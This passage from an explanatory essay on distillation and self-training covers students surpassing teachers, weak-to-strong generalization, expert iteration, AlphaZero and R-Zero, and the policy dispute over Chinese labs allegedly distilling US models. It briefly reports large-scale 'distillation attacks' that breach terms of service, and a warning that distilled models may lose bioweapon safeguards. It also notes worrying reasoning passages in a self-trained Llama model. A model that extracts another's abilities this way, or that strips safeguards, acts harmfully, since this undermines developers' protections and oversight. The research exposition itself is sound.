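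The researchers suggest that a student with enough data can gain most of the teacher's ability directly from that data. But their teacher averaged 66.4, almost 15 points more than the student, so much of its ability clearly did not transfer. Perhaps the student was too small to absorb the rest, or needed the teacher's larger pre-training. Either way, a teacher trained on the same examples as the student could add little more.

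A different teacher helped more. When Liu and colleagues switched to a 70-billion-weight Llama model that Meta had trained on much broader data and with human feedback, the student's average rose by about 4 points, even with the full dataset. The new teacher was no larger than the old one, but it had learned things that the student's examples did not contain, and this made the difference.

The largest gains came from having the teacher produce new examples as well. For school science questions, the researchers had only about 1,100 training examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, the smallest student got 26.7% right, close to what guessing would give on four-option questions. Distillation on the same questions raised this to 38.1%. The researchers also had large models invent and answer 100,000 more questions, trained the student on those, and then distilled it on the original questions. This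 raised the student's score to 70.3%, compared with 91.4% for the teacher.

### Transfer or growth?

These results support the view that compression distillation transfers ability without creating any. R1 scored 79.8 on AIME, and none of the models Guo and colleagues distilled from it scored higher, so distillation did not raise the best score in their table. Some students beat their teachers, but compression usually aims to lose as little ability as possible. Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation is economical, but that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

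A company that distills its best model into a cheaper version for customers has not produced anything more capable than it already had. If a ban is meant to stop the most capable AI systems from becoming more capable, that seems a good reason to exempt compression distillation.

But a company that does not own the teacher can get a better model than it could build on its own. Suppose a small developer's best model is the 32-billion-weight Qwen model that scored 47.0 on AIME. If the developer instead fine-tunes that model's starting version on R1's solutions, its best score rises to 72.6. The world's best model has not improved, but this developer's has, and the developer can build a better model next time. The number of companies near the frontier may matter as much for safety as how far the frontier has moved.

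The gain may be narrow, though. The smallest distilled Qwen model, with 1.5 billion weights, beat two leading commercial models of 2024 on AIME, a mathematics contest, scoring 28.9, compared with 9.3 for GPT-4o and 16.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it was well behind both on the science and programming tests, so it would not have been a replacement for either.

A company that already owns the teacher can also gain, because the student needs less computing. The student uses 7 billion weights per token and R1 uses 37 billion, so the student needs about a fifth as much computing per token. If their solutions are equally long, the student can attempt about 5.3 problems with the computing R1 needs for one. At their AIME success rates, that gives about 2.9 correct solutions for the student and 0.8 for R1, so the student produces more than three times as many despite being less capable.

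The 32-billion-weight student uses almost as many weights per token as R1, so it produces only about 5% more correct answers with the same compute. Its main advantage is that it needs far less memory, since R1 has to keep all 671 billion weights available. Extra answers are useful only if someone can tell which are correct, or if mistakes do little harm.

Many attempts can make up for lower ability. When the 7-billion-weight student answered each AIME problem 64 times and the researchers took its most common answer, its score rose from 55.5 to 83.3. That is higher than R1's score on a single attempt, but it took about 12 times as much computing, and R1 reached 86.7 with the same procedure. GPT-4o's score rose only from 9.3 to 13.4. Taking the most common answer works when a model already finds the right answer fairly often, and distillation is one way to get a small model to that point.

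Distillation matters for a ban because much of AI research consists of work that an existing model can already do, such as running tests or fixing code. With smaller distilled models, a lab could do more of this work with the same amount of computing and so develop its next large model sooner. A rule that applies only to the most capable model would miss that effect. But a faster chip would also speed up this work, and few people would call a chip designed by engineers a case of AI improving AI.

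### The dispute between companies

The dispute over Chinese developers' use of American models is the clearest evidence that transfer matters to companies and governments. In February 2026, OpenAI told members of a House committee on China that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (Defense One, 2026). The same month, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms.

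Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" and notes that leading labs distil their own models for customers. But it objects that competitors can use the technique to acquire abilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them independently. It also warns that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to develop biological weapons.

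On 23 April, the White House issued a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the memorandum's claim that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The White House promised to share information with American companies, develop best practices for defence and explore ways to hold the foreign developers accountable, but the memorandum imposed no penalties.

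According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios said that the foreign developers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models but could sell similar ones for less. The government was therefore objecting to student models that it believed were worse than their teacher models. The surpassing test would not classify any of them as AI improving AI. New York's legislature had a related concern when it wrote its distillation clause.

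Congress began work on penalties at about the same time. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the government identify and publicly list foreign companies that extract abilities from American models, and consider trade restrictions on them. It would also allow the president to block their assets. A House committee approved it 43 to 0 in April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo by the think tank IAPS. It had apparently not passed by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the federal government to pass it.

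In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (CyberScoop, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026), claiming that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy and makes their development much faster and cheaper. China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

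The bill's title calls this theft, but the legal scholar Sokhansanj argues that existing American law mostly does not treat it that way. Copyright protects a model's code, which the student model is never given, but not text a model generated without enough human authorship. Distillation does not by itself copy a patented method. Trade secret law protects information that a company tries to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get ordinary answers from a model. Breaking a company's terms of service is not usually a crime under the main federal computer fraud law, although getting past access controls may be. In his view, the clearest legal violations are in how a company gained access to the model, not in training a student on its answers.

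Sokhansanj also argues for permitting distillation when access is lawful. Distillation helps developers train smaller models, many of them open, and Kratsios himself has called its legitimate use a "vital part" of creating open models. The leading labs trained their own models on other people's writing and benefited from open software and published research. Sokhansanj argues that power over AI would become more concentrated if these labs could stop everyone else from learning from their models' answers.

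IAPS disagrees about how to treat the Chinese campaigns. In an earlier memo, also titled *AI Distillation Attacks*, it describes them as large-scale intellectual property theft and argues for precautionary action whatever their current effect. But it acknowledges that a teacher's outputs do not always improve a student and may not help with reinforcement learning. Its follow-up memo recommends amending the House bill so that the government would treat these campaigns as trade secret theft, which would allow further sanctions.

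It is uncertain how much the Chinese companies gained. Sokhansanj points out that Anthropic attributed only 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, compared with 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, although DeepSeek's models are among China's most powerful. This is weak evidence that distillation is unimportant, because the figures cover only Anthropic's models and DeepSeek may have used others. The DeepSeek-R1 experiment suggests that such amounts could matter, because 800,000 samples were enough to greatly improve several small models. But a large model that is already close to its teacher has less to learn, and not every exchange becomes a useful training example.

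How R1 itself was trained is disputed. Guo and colleagues state that they pre-trained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. The American agencies allege that DeepSeek deliberately distilled American models to train R1. If they are right, R1's students also learned partly from American models, and the experiment understates how much of the students' ability came from elsewhere.

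Sokhansanj wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities and whether it removes safeguards. The most informative study would take a large model already near the frontier and train two copies on equal budgets, one with a stronger model's answers and one without.

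## Can a distilled student become better than its teacher?

Researchers have been training students that beat their teachers since at least 2018, although none of the students distilled from R1 matched it. A perfect copy would only be as good as its teacher, but in most of the cases where the student did better, it had some other advantage, such as a larger network, access to correct answers or ability left over from earlier training. It is therefore often unclear how much of the improvement came from the teacher.

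### Teachers and students of the same size

In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise images, then trained an identical network, starting from new random weights, to match the first one's probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a test with 100 kinds of object, one teacher got 18.25% of the images wrong and its student got 16.95% wrong. Students of the three other networks of the same design also did better than their teachers. On CIFAR-10, an easier test with ten kinds of object, three of the eight students did slightly worse than their teachers.

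The best CIFAR-100 students learned only from their teachers' probabilities, without the correct labels. But the teachers generally classified every training image correctly, so their top answer was nearly always the correct label. They also provided a degree of confidence in each answer. To test how much this mattered, Furlanello and colleagues shuffled the teacher's probabilities for the wrong answers, so they no longer showed which objects look alike. The student still beat its teacher, with an error of 17.84%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving less weight to images the teacher classified with less confidence.

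Each student can teach the next, but the gains levelled off after a few generations. Averaging the predictions of several generations reduced errors further. However, *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that on CIFAR-10, averaging the predictions of networks trained independently, without a teacher, worked better.

Furlanello and colleagues also used weaker networks to teach a stronger design. The weakest teacher had an error of 30.05%, and its student did better, at 24.93%. But the same design had a much lower error, 17.69%, when it was trained on the correct labels instead. The best of the weaker teachers had an error of 19.08%, and its student reached 16.79%, beating both its teacher and the version trained on labels.

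### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used much larger gaps between teacher and student in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. To study how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves, they used a weak model in place of the human supervisors.

They first fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then fine-tuned a large pre-trained model on those labels alone. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with good supervision. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

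PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the copy trained on correct answers 90, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero.

The students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing, though recovery could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. When predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%.

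Burns and colleagues improved results on the language tasks by changing the training penalty to reinforce the student's confident predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The students received no rewards or correct answers during fine-tuning, but they had far more pre-training than their teachers, so it is not very surprising that they did better. They usually did much worse than the copy trained on correct answers, which is the more informative comparison. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that later studies have found the same gap.

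When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell with further training as it learned the teacher's mistakes. Finding the best point to stop would have required the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reached a similar conclusion mathematically, that the weak teacher must do well on new examples and the student must not train on its labels for too long. Burns and colleagues add that their students had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks, which may have made the ability unusually easy to bring out.

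A weak teacher can also help during pre-training. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* trained a student with 1.7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, using 24 different teachers. One teacher had only 0.7 billion weights and had seen 30 billion tokens, yet it raised the student's accuracy on 15 tests by an average of 1.3% in relative terms, or about half a percentage point. The student was also learning from real text and would have beaten this teacher without any distillation. A weaker model can therefore improve a stronger one, which is roughly what happens when a company uses last year's model to help train this year's. The weakest teachers, however, made the student worse.

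### Smaller students that overtook their teachers

It is more surprising when a student overtakes a larger teacher. Several studies reported this in 2026, all using on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.

Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, found that much of a teacher's scoring concerns style. In solutions to maths problems, the average score was 3.5 times as large for wording and formatting as for the mathematics. The paper's method therefore compares the student with its base model and sets the size of each adjustment by how much later training had made a token more or less likely. If the teacher's score points in the same direction as that change, the method pushes the student further that way; otherwise it ignores the token.

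A student with 8 billion weights averaged 76.11% on six maths tests after this training, compared with 73.82% for its 30-billion-weight teacher. The same student averaged 65.74% after ordinary on-policy distillation. It received no reward for correct answers, but its base model supplied information that the teacher did not. But when Fang and colleagues removed the teacher in an experiment with a smaller student, that student's answers shrank to a few tokens and it scored zero on every test.

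The difference in size is also smaller than it looks, because the teacher uses only about 3 billion of its weights for any one token, while the student uses all 8 billion. In the four other pairs of models the researchers tried, the student's average stayed below the teacher's.

*Dr. OPD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did use rewards. The method checks the student's answers against known solutions, or runs the student's code on tests, and estimates for each token whether following the teacher would make success more likely. Training then gives more weight to the teacher's helpful corrections and less to the others. A student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 35.0 on five maths tests, just ahead of its 4-billion-parameter teacher at 34.1, but it remained behind the teacher in programming.

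| Study and models | Task | Teacher | Student after ordinary distillation | Student after selective distillation | Information from outside the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 8B student, 30B teacher | Maths | 73.8 | 65.7 | 76.1 | Student's own base model |
| Fang and colleagues, 4B student, 30B teacher | Maths | 73.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | Student's own base model |
| Wang and colleagues, 1.7B student, 4B teacher | Maths | 34.1 | 25.3 | 35.0 | Known answers |
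| Wang and colleagues, 1.7B student, 4B teacher | Programming | 52.7 | 43.4 | 48.4 | Results of running the code |
| Wang and colleagues, 4B student, 4B teacher with extra reinforcement learning | Maths | 55.2 | 55.6 | 57.8 | Known answers |

The maths result for the 1.7-billion-weight student is weaker than it seems. Wang and colleagues saved several versions of each student during training and reported the one that did best on the test problems. That choice could easily account for the student's 0.9-point lead over its teacher. Further reinforcement learning also raised the 4-billion-weight teacher's score from 34.1 to 55.2, so the student had beaten a model that still had much room to improve.

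### Where the extra ability comes from

One explanation is that a student can average out its teacher's random mistakes. Suppose a teacher labels 25 arithmetic questions that all test the same rule, and each label independently has a 70% chance of being right. A student that cannot memorise every question has to look for one rule that fits most of the labels. There is about a 98% chance that the right labels outnumber the wrong ones, so the student will probably learn the correct rule and then answer all such questions correctly, while the teacher still gets only 70% right.

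This works only if the teacher's mistakes have no pattern. If the teacher always fails on negative numbers, which appear in 30% of the questions, the student can learn that mistake as easily as anything else. Burns and colleagues say their weak models' errors were much harder to deal with than random ones. Even so, their larger students copied fewer of the teachers' errors than the smaller ones did.

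Mathematical work on simple models supports the idea that a student can outperform its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a teacher and a student that are both linear models of the same kind. The student sees too few labels to reproduce the teacher exactly, and what it loses can be mostly error. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse simplified networks in which the student is larger than the teacher. In the best case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. They also identify conditions in which the student does not improve on the teacher.

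A different explanation is that the student already had the ability and the teacher's labels only brought it out. Burns and colleagues believe this is what happened in their experiments. On many of the language tasks, their largest models did about as well with five examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning, so they must have already known most of what they needed. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points out that weak labels can work even when training changes only how the strong model uses its internal representations, and not the representations themselves.

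The same thing may explain part of the gains in maths. Fang and colleagues tested their students without "thinking mode", in which the models reason at length before answering. Early in distillation, one student's responses grew from about 1,700 tokens to around 6,000. The student may partly have been returning to long reasoning that it had learned earlier and that switching off thinking mode had suppressed.

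Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, provide more direct evidence that a student's gains during distillation need not come from the teacher's knowledge. In the answers of a 1.7-billion-weight student, they took the 20% of tokens the student had considered least likely and replaced the teacher's scores for them with a fixed score of −0.5, which made each of these tokens less likely in future. The student improved about as much on a maths contest as it did with a real teacher. In this case, most of the gain seems to have come from making the student less erratic.

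The mathematics of on-policy distillation also helps explain why it tends to bring out ability the student already has. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that common forms of the method multiply the adjustment to each token by the probability the student already gives it. The teacher can quickly raise the probability of a correct next token if the student starts it at 0.3, but if the student gives that token almost no probability, the teacher has little effect in any single training step, however confident it is.

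Several teachers together can also produce a student that is better overall than any one of them. Suppose one teacher scores 80 in maths and 40 in programming, and another scores 40 and 80. A student that learns from both and scores 75 in each subject beats the teachers' averages of 60. It has combined existing abilities, but is still worse than the better teacher in each subject. Wang and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and MiMo-V2-Flash use distillation to combine specialist models in this way. When the teachers answer the same questions, one teacher's labels can also be used to correct another's. Older statistical methods reconcile conflicting labels, while *DC-W2S* (2026), which trains models to check reasoning in biology, selects the most useful examples from noisy labels.

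Rewards add information about when the student is right and the teacher is wrong, because the student's work can be checked against a known answer or a test of the code. The benefit depends heavily on how training uses this information. When Wang and colleagues added an ordinary reinforcement-learning objective to distillation, their smaller student's average maths score rose only from 25.3 to 25.6. It rose to 35.0 when they used the rewards to decide which of the teacher's corrections to follow.

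### When can a student surpass its teacher?

Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Following the Teacher's Footsteps*, give a condition that covers all of these explanations. They call an input to a task student-favoured if the student's error on it is no larger than the teacher's, and teacher-favoured otherwise. The student is better overall if its advantage on the student-favoured inputs outweighs its disadvantage on the teacher-favoured ones.

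Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. On 300 of them, the teacher makes 60 mistakes and the student makes 30. On the other 700, the teacher makes 70 and the student makes 91. The student makes 30 fewer mistakes on the first group and 21 more on the second, so it makes 9 fewer in total.

The student's disadvantage depends on how well it can learn from the teacher, so Feng and colleagues replace it with an upper limit from learning theory. The student is sure to surpass the teacher if

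R_S(teacher) − R_S(student) ≥ O(C / n^α) + ε

R_S is the error a model makes on student-favoured inputs, so the left side is the student's advantage. On the right, C measures how complex the student is, n is the number of training examples from teacher-favoured inputs, and α is a positive number that sets how quickly the student learns from them. The O means the term is correct up to a constant factor, and the term shrinks as n grows. The last term, ε, is the part of the gap that would remain even with unlimited examples, because the student is too small or too different to match the teacher.

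The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the real disadvantage may be smaller than the limit. It is also hard to use for prediction, because one can sort the inputs only by comparing the teacher with the finished student, and nobody knows the constants for a real language model. As a guide for training, it implies that the student should learn from the teacher where the teacher is better and keep its own approach elsewhere.

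Feng and colleagues apply this by fine-tuning the teacher and the student on a task and comparing their penalties on each example. The weight on the teacher's probabilities is the student's penalty divided by the sum of both penalties. If the student's penalty is 3 and the teacher's is 1, the teacher's probabilities get a weight of 0.75 and the correct answer gets 0.25. The smaller students, which learned from correct answers as well as from their teachers, beat those teachers on several tasks, including some in question answering and text classification.

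The clearest example of the condition comes from *Beyond the Teacher* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used no correct answers at first. The study trained models to carry out household tasks, such as heating an apple and putting it on a side table, in a text-based simulation. A small model from Google's Gemma family initially succeeded 16.5% of the time, and its 31-billion-weight teacher 68.9%. Under ordinary on-policy distillation, the student's success rate rose to 82.8% and then fell to 73.7%.

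Zhong and colleagues explain this with a task that requires two correct decisions. Suppose the teacher makes each correctly 83% of the time, so it succeeds in 0.83 × 0.83, or 69%, of attempts. The student makes one decision correctly 99% of the time but the other only 10% of the time, so it succeeds in about 10% of attempts. If distillation quickly raises its accuracy on the weak decision to 83% while hardly affecting the strong one, the student succeeds in 0.99 × 0.83, or 82%, of attempts. With more training, its accuracy on the strong decision falls to 83%, and the student is no better than the teacher.

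The real students behaved much like this. At their best, a Gemma student and a Qwen student each solved 57.4% of the tasks their teachers usually failed. The teachers solved 4.7% and 16.0% of those tasks, respectively. The students still solved more than 93% of the tasks their teachers could usually do. When the students later got worse, it was mainly on tasks where the teacher was unreliable. Armandpour and colleagues at Apple found a related pattern in reading and general-knowledge questions, where the teacher's guidance was more useful on the student's failed attempts than on its successful ones.

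A developer could stop training at the peak, but different kinds of task peaked at different times. Zhong and colleagues instead protected the student's choices in successful attempts whenever the teacher rated them less likely than the student did. This requires knowing whether each attempt succeeded, which the teacher does not supply. Students trained this way finished up to 20 points ahead of their teachers across household tasks, online shopping and science experiments.

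### Stronger teachers and worse students

Many students remain far behind their teachers. Wang and colleagues also tried a 1.7-billion-weight student that had only been pre-trained. With their best method, it averaged 18.6 in maths, compared with the teacher's 34.1. They think the student solved too few problems for the rewards to be informative. Among the students Fang and colleagues trained from their 30-billion-weight teacher, the smallest scored 53.1, more than 20 points below the teacher.

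A better teacher does not always produce a better student. In the pre-training experiments of *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, distillation improved the student's accuracy by 4.3% with a teacher of the same size, by 3.5% with one more than twice as large, and by only 2.8% with one almost five times as large. All three teachers were trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest had been more useful earlier in its training, when it was a worse model.

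Fang and colleagues also found that a higher-scoring teacher did not always produce a higher-scoring student. Under ordinary distillation, their 1.7-billion-weight student scored 42.9 with a teacher that scored 62.0, and 43.2 with one that scored 73.8. With a third teacher, Xiaomi's MiMo, which scored 70.2, the student scored 50.7.

One reason may be that a very capable teacher assigns a low probability to almost everything a small student writes. Ding and Zhang checked the scores teachers gave to final answers in maths. A teacher with 4 billion weights gave a misleading score 30.6% of the time, favouring a wrong answer or discouraging a correct one, and a teacher with 235 billion weights did so 50.6% of the time. The larger teacher discouraged nearly all the answers, right or wrong, so its scores contained almost no information about which were correct.

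### How general are the successes?

Students of the same size as their teachers, or larger, have surpassed them in image recognition, language tasks and chess. This evidence seems fairly general, though it does not show that the teacher was the best source of training. The evidence for smaller students is much narrower. Most of it comes from students with at most 8 billion weights, often from the Qwen family, solving maths problems with easily checked answers. The household tasks are an important exception, because a small student overtook a much larger teacher on them without any reward. But those tasks consist of short decisions in a simulation, and the student's lead shrank as training continued.

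None of these studies shows that a small student became better than its teacher in general. They mostly tested the abilities the students had been trained in, and a student that gains two points in maths may still do much worse than its teacher at everything else. In Wang and colleagues' study, the student that narrowly beat its teacher in maths was more than four points behind it in code.

The evidence suggests that when a company uses its best model to teach a larger successor, the successor will probably surpass that model, but would probably have done so without being trained on its outputs.

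## How can a model improve by training on its own output?

A model can also serve as its own teacher. The two models in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* became slightly worse after training on text they had written themselves, with almost no human design in between. Training a model on only its successful attempts, however, often makes it better. The standard method is expert iteration, which repeats four steps:

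1. The current model writes several attempts at each of many problems.
2. A check, such as a comparison with known answers, selects the successful attempts.
3. The developer trains a model on the selected attempts.
4. The newly trained model writes the next round of attempts.

Suppose the maths tutor solves problems of a certain kind 20% of the time. The chance that eight independent attempts all fail is 0.8^8, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one success is about 83%. If the tutor makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 such problems, about 1,600 of its 8,000 solutions will be correct, covering about 830 problems. The tutor can then train on correct solutions to most of the set, although it would have solved only about 200 of the problems with one attempt at each.

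The selection also determines what the tutor learns. Suppose it solves a problem by algebra in 15% of attempts and by trial and error in 5%, and fails in the other 80%. Of the selected solutions, 75% use algebra and 25% use trial and error, and training moves the tutor towards those proportions. A method the tutor never tries cannot appear among the selected solutions. Rare successes contribute little, since if the tutor solves a problem 1% of the time, there is only about an 8% chance that eight attempts will include a correct solution.

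### From board games to language models

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration with a program that learned to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A neural network called the apprentice immediately suggests a move for a given position. The expert is a search program that simulates 10,000 continuations from the same position and picks the move it explored most. Training teaches the apprentice to predict the expert's choices. The improved apprentice then guides the search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger too.

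A network trained to imitate an ordinary search won 87 of 162 games against it, so it played about as well without looking ahead. A new search guided by that network won 97% of its games against the ordinary one, while an ordinary search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. After many rounds of imitation and guided search, the networks comfortably outperformed the searches from earlier in training.

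Anthony and colleagues explain that each round's progress is limited by how much better the expert is than the current apprentice and by how closely the next apprentice learns to match the expert.

DeepMind's AlphaZero applied the same idea on a far larger scale. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), its network gives a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the game's result. A search uses both to produce better move probabilities, π. The program plays against itself using the search, and training then reduces this penalty, along with a small extra term that discourages large weights:

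(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second part is the same penalty as in distillation from a teacher's probabilities, except that the teacher is the network's own search. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.2 and the search raises it to 0.7, training moves the network's probability towards 0.7.

AlphaZero started from random weights and learned chess by playing against itself. People gave it the rules, which decide who wins, but no human games. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program. In a later match of 100 games, it won 28 and drew the rest. Iterated amplification, a proposal for building safe AI, uses a similar loop.

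### Learning to reason from correct answers

*Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that self-training is harder to keep stable in language tasks than in board games, because language tasks often have no clear rules or reliable automatic checks. Researchers therefore began with questions that had known answers.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on its own reasoning. They put a few worked examples in the prompt and had the model write out its reasoning and answer for each training question. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the fine-tuned model to generate the next round of reasoning and answers.

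This loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions, because its failures provide nothing to train on. The researchers therefore gave the model the correct answer to each question it had missed and asked for reasoning that led to that answer. One question was where you put your grapes just before checking out. Once the model was given the answer, a grocery cart, it only had to explain why. The researchers then removed the hint and trained the model on this reasoning as if it had found the answer unaided.

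On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on the answers alone raised the score to 60.0%, while the loop raised it to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times as large, scored 73.0%. The gains were much smaller on school maths problems, where the score rose from 3.1% to 10.7% and hints made little difference.

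The starting model must already be able to solve enough problems correctly. GPT-2, which is smaller than GPT-J, could not improve this way even on addition, because it produced too few correct solutions to learn from. Correct answers can also hide poor reasoning. A model that guesses on a five-option question is right 20% of the time, and the check then selects whatever reasoning it wrote. Some of GPT-J's selected explanations merely asserted that the answer fitted the question.

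This problem persists. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, and whether another model can work out the answer from that reasoning. It concludes that rewarding correct answers does not ensure either.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied expert iteration to Google's larger PaLM 2 models. The model wrote 32 solutions for each problem in the MATH training set, and the researchers kept at most ten correct ones per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. They left out the hints, which in early trials had produced many more solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning.

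The method raised the larger PaLM 2 model's score on new MATH problems by 6.34 points, mostly in the first round. The model scored 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many solutions reached only 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped more than just producing more data. But on a programming test with fewer training problems, the models got worse after the first round. Their scores on the training problems kept rising, which suggests the models were memorising those problems.

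The models also improved more from training on their own solutions than on solutions written by people, even when Singh and colleagues used one solution of each kind for the same 5,000 or so questions. The researchers suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it already writes. But the smaller PaLM 2 model improved more from training on the larger, stronger model's solutions than on its own.

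### Models that set their own problems

Expert iteration still needs a supply of problems, and newer systems have the model write those too. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes and solves programming puzzles. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might double every number in a list and drop any result over 10, so the input [3, 4, 6] gives the output [6, 8]. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write the program from examples. Ordinary Python software runs the code to check the answer.

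The model also receives a reward for setting useful puzzles. If it solves a puzzle in a share s of its attempts, the reward for setting that puzzle is 1 − s, or zero if all or none of the attempts succeed. A puzzle it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one it solves in six of eight earns 0.25. This encourages the model to set hard puzzles that it can sometimes solve.

A Qwen programming model with 7 billion weights improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and maths tests. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. The Qwen model's maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it practised only on code. Larger models gained more overall, from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 13.2 with 14 billion. The 3-billion-weight model levelled off on tasks similar to its practice puzzles, while the larger ones were still improving after 200 training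 steps. A Llama model gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-selected maths problems. Zhao and colleagues report that the Llama model occasionally wrote worrying passages in its reasoning.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the Python check as well. It uses two copies of one base model, a challenger that writes maths questions and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The challenger's reward is 1 − 2|a − 0.5|, where a is the share of answers that match the label. The reward is 1 if five of the ten match and 0.2 if nine do. The solver then trains on questions where three to seven answers matched.

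The table shows each solver's average maths score after every round.

| Qwen3 base model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion weights | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion weights | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The largest model kept improving the longest, but it gained only about one point over the next two rounds and then lost 2.6 points. One likely reason is that the labels got worse as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues checked the labels against GPT-4o's answers and found that 79% were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third.

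The "zero data" label on both systems applies only to the extra training, since their base models had already learned from a vast amount of human writing. Many of their successors also use outside material. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Few uses some human-labelled examples, and SPICE writes its questions and answers from documents. The paper's own method records the solver's recurring mistakes and uses that record to write new questions.

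*INFUSER* (2026) also starts from documents, and its question-writer and solver improve together. The solver learned more maths and coding from an 8-billion-weight question-writer that adapted to it than from a fixed one with 32 billion weights.

Other researchers have extended the idea beyond maths and code. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching for information, and reports that they match or beat models trained on human-selected questions. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a model that writes code to draw pictures, so another model can practise answering questions about them. For tasks with no clear right answer, *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the challenger and solver, starting from ready-made preference pairs.

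These newer systems seem to have diminishing returns too. On open-ended tasks, *SCOPE* (2026) found that gains shrank over three rounds, even though the challenger kept setting harder tasks. Weaker base models gained the most, the opposite of what *Absolute Zero* found, so there is no simple rule for which models benefit most from self-training.

### New ability or greater reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Much of the dispute concerns a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt:

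pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The 83% in the tutor example is a pass@8 score. If training only makes a model more reliable, it should raise pass@1 but not pass@k at large k.

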